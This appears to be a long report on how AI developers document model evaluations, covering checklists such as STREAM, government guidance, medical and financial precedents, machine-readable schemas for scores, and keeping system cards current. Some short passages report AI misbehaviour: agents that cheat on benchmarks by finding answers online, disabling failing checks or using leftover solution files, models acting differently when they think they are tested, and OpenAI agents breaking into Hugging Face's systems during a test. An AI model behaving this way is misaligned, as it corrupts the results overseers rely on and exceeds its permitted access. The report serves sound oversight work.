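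- Anthropic's best-documented test of Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23.
- Google DeepMind's best-documented tests met 5 of 19.

No report met the remaining seven criteria. In particular, none gave a sample question, described the elicitation in full or specified which results would have changed the developer's conclusion about risk.

The three developers often left out different information when they reported on the same test. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory work. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Each company could have filled some of its gaps by adopting a competitor's reporting practices.

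Reed and colleagues work through an example of each kind of omission. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it was better than they were but not whether it was good enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other papers, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the others, which changes how worrying the results look. But the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, in which they had to find every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one. Because differences like this can favour the model, a human baseline needs its own metadata.

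The same difference in format affected the o3 report. OpenAI used the easier version, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, later ran both models on the harder version, where o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The models may have tied on the easier version because scores had reached its ceiling. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but it could not have flagged a departure from SecureBio's recommended method because SecureBio published that method only afterwards.

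Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4's results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but did not show any of them, so readers could not tell whether the questions called for recalling facts or for planning. STREAM would have required an example question, with the dangerous parts blacked out, and a measure of uncertainty, which matters for such a small test. If a model gets about half of 33 questions right, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 17 percentage points either side of its score.

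These grades measure how far the reports were from one group's idea of full disclosure. They are not evidence that the companies ignored an accepted rule, because all three reports came out before STREAM. All three graders helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others could reasonably grade some items differently. The sample probably makes the industry look better than it is, because Reed and colleagues chose companies that already published a good deal. Some other companies had released no report on their main model, or one with too little in it to grade.

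The grades are also old, and each of the three companies has since released several generations of models. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time, but they did not measure the trend. They recommended repeating the grading on newer reports.

### What government evaluators recommend

Government bodies have published their own lists, which are shorter and apply to many more kinds of test. ISED Canada, the department that houses Canada's AI safety institute, proposes that every evaluator disclose at least five things: the purpose of the test, the method, the version and settings of the model, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflict of interest. Staufer and colleagues found that reports were weakest on conflicts of interest.

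ISED Canada wants confidence intervals in almost every report. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a second model with 87 correct may be no better. The department also suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments and for the model's developer, who may need to know exactly how a tester broke the safeguards.

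The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, from July 2026, gives more practical detail for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic scoring. The network has ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The document recommends that evaluators keep complete logs and record the model version, the company hosting the model, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. They should also report how much reasoning effort they allowed, whether safeguards were on, and any statement by the model that it thought it was being tested, because the model might behave differently in ordinary use.

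The network also asks evaluators to document how they arrived at the final set-up. Evaluators who try many prompts and report the best score on the same questions will overstate the model's ability. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions to tune the set-up and keeping the other 20–30% for the final score. On small tests, this makes the final score less precise. A quarter of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions is about 50, and a score of 71% has a standard error of 6.4 points on 50 questions, compared with 3.2 on all 198. If a report omits the split, readers cannot see the risk of an inflated score or the loss of precision.

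Much of this builds on a document from NIST, the US standards agency. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation sought public comment on a first draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft. The practices are voluntary, and one of the draft's three main sections covers analysing and reporting results. According to the trade news site Executive Gov, the reporting advice includes giving confidence intervals or standard errors, qualifying claims and not generalising beyond what the benchmark tested. Comments closed on 31 March, and the international network was still citing the draft in July.

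A companion publication from NIST, AI 800-3, covers how to calculate the uncertainty. It uses a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question along with each system's accuracy, and tests it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The method correctly estimated how the models would do on similar questions, and it measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing approaches that don't use such a model. Different methods can give confidence intervals of different widths, and a content standard that requires only "a confidence interval" allows any of them, so the report should also name the method.

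### What CONSORT achieved in medicine

McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) as an example of a reporting standard that helped an established field. Medical researchers and journal editors first published this checklist for randomised trials in 1996. Many journals endorse it, typically by recommending or requiring it in their instructions to authors. Researchers could therefore compare journals that endorsed it with journals that did not.

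In a 2012 Cochrane review, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues combined 50 such studies, covering 16,604 trials. Trials in endorsing journals had more complete reports on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest was for allocation concealment, which means keeping the staff who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Without it, a doctor can steer healthier patients towards the new drug. In endorsing journals, 45% of trials described it adequately, compared with 22% in other journals.

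The checklist may account for only part of this gap. Journals that endorsed CONSORT may have had stricter editors or attracted better-trained authors anyway, and fewer than 8% of the evaluations adjusted for such differences. Even if the checklist caused the whole gap, more than half of the trials in endorsing journals still did not adequately describe a basic protection against bias.

Progress across medicine as a whole was slower. *The quality of reports of randomised trials in 2000 and 2006* (Hopewell, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) compared trials from those two years in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. Reporting improved on several items, but in 2006, ten years after the first version of CONSORT, only 34% of trials described how the researchers had generated the random sequence, and 25% described allocation concealment. Reporting of who was blinded, meaning who did not know which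 treatment a patient was getting, had not improved.

AI developers would probably follow a voluntary list less closely than medical researchers did. A medical journal can refuse a paper that lacks required items, though many editors don't enforce this, but a company publishes its own system card and no one can reject it. But there are few leading AI developers, so a few analysts could grade every major system card soon after release, as Reed and colleagues did for three, and publish the results. Medical researchers publish many thousands of trials a year, far too many for anyone to grade in full. No one has tested whether developers would respond to a public grade.

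### The danger of box-ticking

CONSORT's record mainly shows authors omitting checklist items. Critics of fixed lists also worry that authors will complete the items with uninformative text. ISED Canada warns that overly rigid formats may encourage gaming or limit innovation.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by making their questions specific. They ask what domain experience the writers of the test questions had and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. They avoid questions such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, because almost any sentence would do as an answer. Specific questions are harder to answer vaguely, and a false answer would be a misstatement that someone could later expose. But they also make the list longer, and Staufer and colleagues point out that thorough reporting takes time that auditors often lack. McCaslin and colleagues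 reply that many of their criteria need only a few sentences and that a template might even save developers time. They tested this by writing sample answers themselves, but nobody has yet published a measurement of how long a developer's staff would take.

Specific questions also do not ensure correct answers. A sample factsheet by Bordes and colleagues for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, lists 80 curated questions and then classifies the test as a continuously running arena. That description fits Chatbot Arena, a separate project by the MT-Bench researchers in which the public votes on answers. The mistake is innocent and would mislead few experts, but it occurred in an example meant to show others how to use the form. Somebody has to check that a checklist's answers are correct as well as complete.

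Staufer and colleagues concede that standards alone cannot verify what auditors disclose, and note that other fields rely on formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. Outsiders can easily check some items, such as the number of questions in a public benchmark, but they have almost no way to check others, such as whether a safety team had two weeks to consider the results. For items that outsiders can't check, a checklist can at most get a named company to make the claim on record.

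### Tests of agents

A list written for question-and-answer tests will miss much of what determines an agent's score, such as the details of its harness. The international network's guidance does not cover agent tests, because they raise further questions about the agent's reliability, its scaffold and the isolated computer environment it works in. The network still considers many of the practices applicable to such tests.

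STREAM covers agents briefly. Developers must describe the scaffold, the tools and the environment, but if they used an openly available scaffold, they need only name it. That may be too little, because a name without a version can refer to different procedures. For example, a change in data-processing software altered Batzner and colleagues' rerun of a HELM benchmark.

STREAM also has no separate criterion for whether anyone checked the logs for cheating. The network advises evaluators to look for models that search for a benchmark's answers online, switch off failing checks or find solution files left in the test environment. An agent that does this gets a high score without having the ability being tested, so readers need to know whether the agent had internet access and whether anyone looked for cheating in the logs.

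These gaps are a reason to revise the lists, and CONSORT offers a medical precedent. Its editors have updated the core checklist several times, most recently in 2025, and other groups have written extensions for particular designs, such as trials that randomise whole clinics instead of patients. McCaslin and colleagues call their standard version 1 and expect it to be relatively straightforward to extend to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. But revision makes grades harder to compare over time. If a developer satisfies 15 criteria under one version and 15 under a longer successor, its reporting may still have changed, so graders should give the version of the standard with each grade.

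### Too many standards

In 2026, the candidates for a reporting standard include EvalCards, Evaluation Cards and Eval Factsheets, each from a different group. The examples in Eval Factsheets are even headed "Evaluation Card". There are also model cards, system cards and audit cards, guidance from NIST and the international network, and a report template from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation that ISED Canada mentions. A developer might reasonably wait to see which of these lasts before adopting one.

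Despite their similar names, the proposals mostly document different things. A system card could include an EvalCard for the overall results, link to a factsheet for each benchmark, contain an audit card for any outside testing and follow STREAM in its section on biological risks. Bordes and colleagues designed their factsheets to be combined with other documents in this way.

The proposals conflict in places. Bordes and colleagues want developers to link to a single factsheet so that nobody has to repeat the description of a benchmark. STREAM gives no credit for information that is available only through a link. A developer who relies on the factsheet will therefore lose marks under STREAM for human baselines, the origin of the answer key and anything else the report leaves out. Software could resolve this by copying the relevant parts of the factsheet into each report, but only if both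 documents store them in matching fields.

Under most of the proposals, a report should state in some form what the test measures, how testers ran and scored it, and what is known about its limits. STREAM and the government guidance add the exact model version, the settings and a measure of uncertainty. Developers could report all of these items now, before the other requirements are settled. Reporting them would have prevented the confusion over LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores. For the biological tests, readers also needed human baselines and sample questions. These cases favour a short list for every evaluation, with longer supplements for tests on which safety decisions depend.

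## Putting results in machine-readable form

A PDF system card can contain every item on a reporting checklist and still be hard for a program to use. To find out which published SWE-bench Verified scores came from all 500 problems, someone has to open each developer's report, find the right footnote and work out which score it refers to. If every developer entered the number of problems used in a field with the same name, a program could check thousands of scores at once. It could also reject any report in which that field was empty or contained a word instead of a number.

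A schema lets results be recorded in machine-readable form, and it can make some fields compulsory. The schema behind Every Eval Ever stores each record in JSON, a common text format of field names and values. Batzner and colleagues designed it with structured comments from about 40 researchers and looser feedback from about 110. They included a field only if at least one source already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected others to be able to report it in future.

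### One score as a record

Under version 0.2.2 of the schema, the invented score of 71% for model X, with 141 correct answers out of 198, would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "benchmark-y/developer-x_model-x/1773705600",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1773705600",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "source_organization_name": "Developer X",
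    "evaluator_relationship": "first_party"
  },
  "eval_library": { "name": "harness-z", "version": "1.4.0" },
  "model_info": {
    "name": "Model X",
    "id": "developer-x/model-x-2026-03-12",
    "inference_platform": "developer-x"
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "Benchmark Y",
    "source_data": { "dataset_name": "Benchmark Y", "source_type": "other" },
    "generation_config": {
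      "generation_args": {
        "temperature": 1.0,
        "prompt_template": "harness-z standard prompt"
      }
    },
    "metric_config": {
      "min_score": 0,
      "max_score": 1,
      "score_type": "continuous",
      "metric_id": "accuracy",
      "lower_is_better": false
    },
    "score_details": {
      "score": 0.712,
      "uncertainty": {
        "standard_error": { "value": 0.032 },
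        "num_samples": 198
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The first three fields identify the record. `schema_version` specifies which edition of the rules software should apply. `evaluation_id` combines the benchmark, the model and a time. `retrieved_timestamp` is the time someone created the record (here, 17 March 2026), in seconds since the start of 1970. The time of the test has its own optional field, because people who copy scores from a leaderboard often don't know when the test took place.

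The source block, `source_metadata`, records where the score came from. The value `evaluation_run` means the record comes from a run of the test, while `documentation` would mean someone copied the score from a paper or leaderboard. `first_party` means the model's developer produced the score. The label covers only the tester's relationship to the model, so a company that tests a rival's model on its own benchmark counts as a third party. EvalEval's *Review summary* from July 2026 lists 79 open comments on the schema, and one commenter asks why the field leaves out the evaluator's relationship to the benchmark's creators. The next field, `eval_library`, gives the harness and its version.

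`model_info` identifies the model, its dated version and the service that ran it. If the tester had run the model on their own computers, they would have entered the software's name and version, because the same model can give different outputs under different software.

The rest of the record concerns the result. `source_data` identifies the questions, with the value `other` covering private datasets and anything else without a public address. `generation_config` holds the settings. Contributors are supposed to omit any setting they don't know, so that nobody mistakes a default for the value actually used. `metric_config` contains the information needed to interpret the score. This can be essential because 0.31 is a fairly good score on a test of toxic output, where lower is better, but a poor one on many coding tests. `score_details` holds the score and its uncertainty.

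The record has no separate field to show that model X wrote out its answers and the harness marked the final letters. Readers can only infer this from the harness's name and version, unless a free-text description mentions it. This matters because a difference of this kind caused LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores to differ.

An optional second file has one line for each test question, with the prompt, the model's output, the correct answer and the score. For agents, it can hold the whole sequence of messages and tool calls. Each line can also include a hash, a short code calculated from the question and its correct answer, so identical questions with identical answers get the same code. Hashes helped Batzner and colleagues when they reran the HELM benchmark about product listings. The official run and the rerun each had 1,000 examples with the same identification numbers but no hashes in common,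 so anyone matching the examples by number would have unknowingly compared the model's answers to different questions.

### Converters and validation

Few evaluators would write such records by hand, so Batzner and colleagues provide converters for the logs of three harnesses: HELM, EleutherAI's harness and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect AI. Volunteers have added converters for more than a dozen leaderboards and other collections.

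A converter has to collect and parse data as well as rename fields. HELM spreads the details of a run over several files, so the converter takes the settings from one, the prompts and outputs from another and the average scores from a third. EleutherAI's harness often stores the model's details as one long string, which the converter splits using rules of thumb.

Some of these rules fill gaps in ways that could mislead. If HELM's files don't record when a test was run, the converter substitutes the time of retrieval. If a log from EleutherAI's harness has no numeric score for a question, the converter enters a score of zero and marks the answer wrong. Readers of the converted file then can't tell a wrong answer from a missing score. This default is hard to reconcile with "We do not impute", which the EvalEval Coalition lists as the first principle of Evaluation Cards. The converter probably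 does this because the item-level schema requires a score, and required fields can produce false data when the true value is missing.

Before a record enters the collection, software checks that the required fields are present and that values have the right type, and it warns about likely duplicates. These checks would catch a temperature of "warm" or a misspelt `first_party`, but not a developer entering 0.812 for model X instead of 0.712. A stricter validator could recalculate the average from the item-level file, where one exists, but Batzner and colleagues do not list this among their checks.

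### Incomplete and duplicate records

Batzner and colleagues accept records with most of the optional fields empty. Requiring complete records would have excluded nearly every public result, because almost all lack a basic setting. IBM Research, which helps lead the project, also says that allowing blanks keeps valuable data in the system.

The drawback is that a valid record can contain very little information. The schema requires a harness version, for example, but accepts "unknown". Contributors entered the harness name in many different ways when evaluators had used their own code instead of a standard harness. According to EvalEval, the maintainers still had to decide in July whether to allow "unknown" in every kind of field, including numeric ones. Analysts can discard incomplete records, but the rest will come disproportionately from testers who keep and share their logs, and may not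 represent evaluations in general.

The second choice was to give every run its own random identifier. Calculating identifiers from the model, benchmark and settings would automatically give two records of the same evaluation the same identifier, but it would work badly when most settings are missing. Two runs at different temperatures would share an identifier if neither record mentioned temperature, and software would merge them. Even identical set-ups can give different scores, as in the rerun of the customer-service test, and both results are worth keeping.

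Because the identifiers are random, two people who copy the same leaderboard entry create two records. The readable `evaluation_id` doesn't prevent this, because it includes the retrieval time and so changes if someone copies the same score a day later. The validator flags records with the same model, benchmark, metric and evaluator but doesn't reject them, so anyone who analyses the data has to decide which ones to merge.

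Duplicates waste space, and an analyst who averages all the scores for a model will count some of them twice. Worse, a repeated score can look like independent confirmation. For example, LLM Stats is a website that gathers scores from other sources. If a developer reports 80% and LLM Stats repeats it, the collection may seem to contain matching first-party and third-party results. In July, the maintainers were reviewing a proposed fix that would base the first-party or third-party label on who originally produced the score.

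### Defining the metric

Perplexity shows why a record has to define its metric as well as name it. Researchers often use perplexity to check how much they have damaged a model by compressing it to make it cheaper to run. Perplexity is e^(L/N), where L, the total prediction error, is the sum of −ln(p) over all the tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the length of the text in tokens or words, and EleutherAI's harness also reports a version per byte. Papers often don't specify which unit they used. Batzner and colleagues calculated perplexity per token and per word for two models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last column is calculated from their figures.

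| Model | Per token | Per word | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 | 1.28 |

Suppose a researcher takes the figure of 5.47 for Llama 2 from a paper, compresses the model and measures 8.80 per word. The compression has done almost no harm, but it would seem to have ruined the model if the researcher compared the two figures directly.

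The choice between per-token and per-word perplexity also affects comparisons between models. The logarithm of a perplexity is the average error per token or per word. Llama 2's average error is 29% lower than OPT's per token but only 13% lower per word. Llama 2 splits the same text into more tokens, so its total error is divided by a larger number and its advantage looks larger per token. Because the ratio of tokens to words differs between the two models, no single conversion factor works for both.

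Every Eval Ever has fields for a metric's identifier, unit and parameters, so a contributor can specify perplexity per word. But these fields are optional. The metric block always requires only one field, which records whether lower scores are better, so a record labelled simply "perplexity" could pass. The metric identifier had nine open comments in the July review, more than any other field.

### Matching names and benchmarks

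People can also fill in the same field in different ways. In a table of the models with the most runs in Every Eval Ever, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" comes seventh with 610 runs and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" comes eighth with 604, but combined they would come second.

Evaluation Cards tries to fix this afterwards. Its software takes each name through up to four steps and stops at the first that succeeds.

1. Look for the exact name in a table of known aliases.
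2. Ignore capitals and punctuation and look again, so that "MMLU-Pro" and "mmlu pro" match.
3. Remove certain endings, such as those that mark a compressed copy of a model, and look again.
4. Leave the name as it is and put it forward for a person to review.

The software keeps the original name next to the standard one. For `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, it files the result under GPT-4o and stores the date separately, so a reader can look up results for the model in general or for that version. The third step is riskier because it can file a compressed model's score under the original model's name, which suits a casual reader but not someone who wants to know how compression affected performance.

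A standard name is not enough to identify a benchmark, because one name can refer to a family of tests, a single test or part of one. Reuel and colleagues therefore give each score a path with up to five levels. They use GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" as an example.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | a named collection that combines several benchmarks | Artificial Analysis |
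| Benchmark | one dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | a part of the benchmark | advanced math |
| Metric | the scoring rule | accuracy |

A HELM record for GPT-4o, for example, contains scores on five benchmarks and a "Mean score" of 0.634. The software separates the mean from the other scores and labels it as a summary, so that it doesn't enter rankings as a sixth benchmark. Every Eval Ever itself has no field for this distinction, and one commenter in the July review complained that their own software had to guess which entries were averages.

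The software also keeps HELM's metric for MMLU-Pro, "COT correct", separate from plain accuracy because that metric applies when the model reasons step by step. This avoids some false comparisons, but two scores that a knowledgeable reader would compare may never appear side by side.

### The four signals

Once the names match, Evaluation Cards calculates four signals to warn readers about weaknesses in a result or its documentation.

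| Signal | What the software checks |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | whether the record has the basic settings needed to rerun the test |
| Completeness | what share of 28 items the benchmark's documentation contains |
| Provenance | who reported the score, whether anyone else did, and which risks relate to the benchmark |
| Comparability | whether scores for the same model, benchmark and metric differ by more than 5% of the metric's range |

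For an ordinary test, the June version of the reproducibility signal gives temperature and maximum output length a value of 1 if the record includes them and 0 if it doesn't. The formula is

G = 1 − (temperature × output length)

Model X's record has a temperature but no output limit, so G = 1 − (1 × 0) = 1, and the software flags it. The warning is fair, but a record with neither setting also gets G = 1, so readers have to check the list of missing fields to tell the two cases apart.

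The plain-language version could mislead them further. Reuel and colleagues give non-technical readers the message "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Model X's record does identify the prompt but lacks the output limit, which the message doesn't mention.

Completeness has a different weakness. It is a simple average, so every item counts equally. A benchmark whose documentation lacked only instructions for calculating its score would get 27/28, or 96%, the same as one that lacked only its licence.

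### The 5% threshold

To see how the comparability signal works, suppose an independent group repeats the test of model X and gets 152 correct answers instead of 141. The scores are 0.768 and 0.712, and the metric runs from 0 to 1. The difference is therefore (0.768 − 0.712) / (1 − 0), or 5.6% of the range, and the software flags a disagreement.

Chance could easily explain a 5-point difference between two runs. If model X had an independent 71% chance of answering each of the 198 questions correctly, the standard error of the difference would be √(2 × 0.71 × 0.29 / 198), or 4.6 points. Two identical runs would then differ by more than 5 points over a quarter of the time. The real rate would be lower, because models answer many questions the same way every time, but some false alarms would remain.

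On long tests, the software can instead miss gaps that are far too large to be due to chance. With 12,000 questions, the same formula gives a standard error of 0.6 points. A gap of 4 points would be almost seven standard errors, but the software would not flag it.

The threshold also works poorly for some metrics. If one tester finds harmful answers in 0.5% of cases and another in 4%, the second rate is eight times the first, but the gap is under 5 points. Perplexity has no upper limit, so the formula has no range to divide by.

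Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold ignores sampling variance and suggest different thresholds for different metrics as a possible extension. A better rule would test whether the gap is larger than chance would produce and whether it is large enough to matter for that metric. Every Eval Ever already has fields for the standard error and the number of questions. If both testers have shared item-level files, software could also compare their results question by question.

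### Describing the test as well as the score

An Every Eval Ever record describes the result of a test. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for describing the test itself. It builds on Croissant, an existing format for describing datasets, and normally uses two files. The "task problem" sets out what the benchmark's creators provide and what test-takers must supply. In a simplified example for MMLU, this file points to the questions and requires an accuracy score and answers given as letters from A to D. The "task solution" refers back to the problem file and adds a model, its answers and its scores. Software can then check whether the solution supplies everything the problem requires.

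A benchmark's creators would have to write the problem file only once. Evaluators could link to it, and software could copy the relevant parts into each report. This would help settle the disagreement between Eval Factsheets and STREAM over whether a link is enough.

Benjelloun and colleagues want to go further and have an AI agent read the description and write new code for the test, so that others can check a result without the original software. In a small trial, they tried to reproduce one model's results from each of five benchmark papers. Agents working from task files implemented 97.1% of the metrics correctly, compared with 90% for agents working from the PDFs. Both methods scored 100% on four of the papers, but on the fifth, which was about brain scans, the figures were 85.7% and 50%. People could guide each agent with up to three prompts, and Benjelloun and colleagues present the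 trial only as a test of feasibility.

New code written from a description could also bring back the confusion over LLaMA 65B. The MMLU example requires a letter from A to D but doesn't specify how to get one from the model, so two programmers could follow it and still choose different scoring methods. A fuller description could rule this out, but in the trial, agents sometimes replaced a complicated scoring rule with a simpler one even when they had the task file.

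In the trial, AI agents wrote the task files from the papers and captured an average of 97.4% of the required information, missing only three settings in a single paper. Agents could therefore do much of the work of converting old reports, with people checking the settings. Structured data from evaluators would still be useful, because agents can't recover a temperature that nobody published, and a developer who exports the settings directly from a log avoids the risk of misreading.

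### Company accounts in XBRL

Machine-readable disclosure is much older in financial reporting. In 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring the largest listed companies to file their accounts in a format called XBRL, and it extended the rule to smaller ones over the next two years. XBRL attaches a tag from a shared dictionary to each figure, along with the company, the period and the currency. A program can then collect every listed company's revenue without interpreting the text of the reports. A company that finds no suitable tag can create its own.

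The cost has been modest for most companies. The American Institute of CPAs, an accountants' association, surveyed small listed companies in 2018 and found that they paid a median of $2,500 a year to have an outside firm prepare and file the data. The average had fallen by 45% since 2014. A Nasdaq survey of 151 listed companies in the same year found higher costs, with a median of $7,500 and an average of $20,000 a quarter. A large AI developer could easily afford these sums, but an academic group might not be able to.

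Accuracy was a bigger problem, at least at first. Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues (2010), in *Does it add up?*, checked the arithmetic in early filings by large companies and found errors in about a quarter of them. Many were figures entered with the wrong sign. These companies had professional accountants and a legal duty to file, so volunteers who copy AI scores from leaderboards will probably make mistakes too. The industry group XBRL US later published automatic checks for common errors, such as negative values for items that cannot be negative. Maintainers of AI evaluation records could write similar checks, for instance to flag an accuracy of 71 on a scale from 0 to 1.

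Custom tags also weakened comparability. In *Flex or Break?* (2011), Debreceny and colleagues found that 40% of a sample of company-created tags were unnecessary, because the dictionary already had an equivalent. Every Eval Ever's `additional_details` fields carry the same risk. They let contributors record things that the designers didn't foresee, but two people can record the same setting under different names, and a program won't match them.

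Evidence on the benefits is mixed. *Initial evidence on the market impact of the XBRL mandate* (Blankespoor, Miller and White, 2014) found that the gap between buying and selling prices for a company's shares widened around its annual report after it adopted XBRL. Traders typically widen this gap when they fear that others know more than they do, so the format may at first have helped investors who already knew how to use it. By contrast, *Leveling the Playing Field between Large and Small Institutions* (Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim, 2018) found that small investment institutions responded more strongly to annual reports, relative to large ones, after the rule took effect. By analogy, structured AI results may help specialists first and reach buyers or officials only when someone builds tools for those groups, as Reuel and colleagues are trying to do.

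### What structure can repair

A common format works best for information that evaluators have already published in scattered places, such as the SWE-bench Verified set-ups. It also lets software find missing settings.

A machine-readable format helps much less with false values and bad tests. To detect faults like the broken problems in SWE-bench Verified, someone has to read the questions and the model's answers, so the optional item-level file may be the most valuable part of the record. Developers usually have this material in their logs already. When they can't publish it because the questions are dangerous or would leak into training data, they could still export the settings and scores and attach that file to the system card.

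## Keeping a report current after release

Even a complete, machine-readable record describes one test of one version of a model. If the developer of model X retrains it in June, the 71% from March is still correct for the March version, but it no longer describes the model customers are using. A living report would need a revision to cover the June version.

### Four reasons to revise

A developer may need to revise a report for four main reasons, and only some of them call for new tests.

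| Reason | Example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| The model or its safeguards changed | the developer retrains model X | new runs of every test the change could affect |
| The test changed or proved faulty | the harness cut long answers short | a new run, or new marks for the saved answers |
| New results arrived | an outside group tests model X | a dated note |
| Use revealed a new failure | users find a way to get dangerous medical advice | an immediate warning, then a new test |

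Retraining is the hardest case because it can unintentionally change behaviour, so the developer can't safely assume that any test is unaffected. A change to the safeguards affects fewer tests. OpenAI, for example, runs many of its safety tests on the model alone, without the product's additional safeguards. A new output filter can't change those scores, so only tests of the complete product need to be rerun.

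When a test proves faulty, the repair depends on the fault. If the answer key was wrong, software can mark the saved answers again with almost no effort. If the harness cut the answers short, someone has to run the model again. If the questions themselves are broken, as many were in SWE-bench Verified, neither repair helps and the report needs a warning.

New results usually need only a note with a date and a link. For example, SecureBio's later score for o3 on the harder virology test could have gone into OpenAI's report without OpenAI running any tests itself. When a new failure appears in use, readers need a warning before anyone has had time to write a test for it. A test is still worth writing, because running it before and after a fix shows whether the fix worked.

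### OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub

In May 2025 OpenAI opened a web page, the *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), to keep some safety results current. OpenAI explained that system cards describe safety results at launch, and promised to update the hub periodically. Visitors could compare several OpenAI models on each test. The tests covered whether models refuse forbidden requests, how well they resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), how often they make factual errors, and which instruction they follow when two conflict. OpenAI called these a subset of its safety tests and referred readers to the system cards for a fuller picture.

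It is unclear how often OpenAI kept its promise. It seems to have revised the hub at least once, because an undated tutorial, *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, lists tests that the launch text did not mention, including a newer set called Production Benchmarks. The launch page had a "last updated" date but no change log, so a later visitor could not have told from such a page what had changed or when.

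According to ConductAtlas, a service that archives changes to companies' web pages, OpenAI's main safety page linked to a different site, the deployment safety hub, by September 2026. It is also unclear whether OpenAI ever formally closed the old hub. The new site mostly has a separate document for each release, so readers can no longer see many models' results on one test in a simple view, as they could on the old hub. The new reports are much fuller, though, and at least one has a detailed change log.

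### One family of models, many documents

The documents can accumulate quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on 26 June for a limited release to selected partners, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July. On 3 August OpenAI added a passage to the July card about GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. OpenAI dated the passage, but the card's web page and PDF both still give 9 July as the publication date. A citation that gives only the title and that date therefore doesn't show whether the person citing the card had seen the new passage.

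Three days later OpenAI updated two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, in ChatGPT, but Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the old versions. The release document, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), calls the old and new versions July and August. From then on, a score for "GPT-5.6 Sol" was ambiguous unless it included the month.

OpenAI has covered more of the GPT-6 family in a single card. The change log of the GPT-6 Astra card lists further updates after the clarifications of 9 September. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. That day it also added an appendix on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later it added another on dots, always-on agents powered by Astra.

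Even so, the information about one model is spread widely. The site's index, OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, lists further documents from October. To describe GPT-6 Luna in late 2026, a reader would have to combine four documents:

- the GPT-6 Astra card, whose main text explains the tests and whose appendix gives Luna's results;
- the GPT-5.6 card, because the appendix refers readers there for the details of Luna's safeguards;
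- an October update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna;
- an addendum on Luna dated 29 October.

The reference to the GPT-5.6 card is fragile because OpenAI edits that card too. If OpenAI revised the card's safeguards section to describe a later change to GPT-5.6, the description of GPT-6 Luna would also change, with no entry in the GPT-6 log. A link to a dated version would prevent this. The practice of referring to earlier cards for safeguards is at least a year old. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, relied on two earlier cards for most of its account of the safeguards.

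Separate documents can also be published late. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, but it did not publish its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) until 27 October. For those 24 days, the published card described an older version. OpenAI reported that the update reduced poor responses by 65–80%, so the old card probably made the model look worse than it was.

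Other developers have also spread their safety information over several documents. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a group at the software company Red Hat, found that Anthropic published system cards and addenda, which tracked new abilities and their hazards. Google relied on model cards, with separate safety documents for developers. The group's main criticism was that cards did not list the security and safety problems that developers had fixed in the current release. OpenAI has since partly addressed this. Its GPT-6 Astra card describes controls on training and testing that the company introduced after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test.

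### Red Hat's automatically generated card

Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a Hazard-Aware System Card, which software would produce each time a developer builds a new release. Much of the card's information already exists in the developer's systems, and the proposed method collects it in four steps.

1. At each stage of the build, software saves the relevant facts in a data file, such as the model version, the safeguard settings, the test results and the known hazards.
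2. A script merges these files and puts the contents into a template.
3. Other software checks the card against a schema and adds a digital signature.
4. The developer publishes the card under the same version number as the release, as a web page for people and a data file for programs.

The signature lets readers confirm that the card came from the developer and that nobody has altered it since, but it is not evidence that the contents are true. A customer's software could also read the card before installing an update and refuse any release that has a known hazard with no recorded response.

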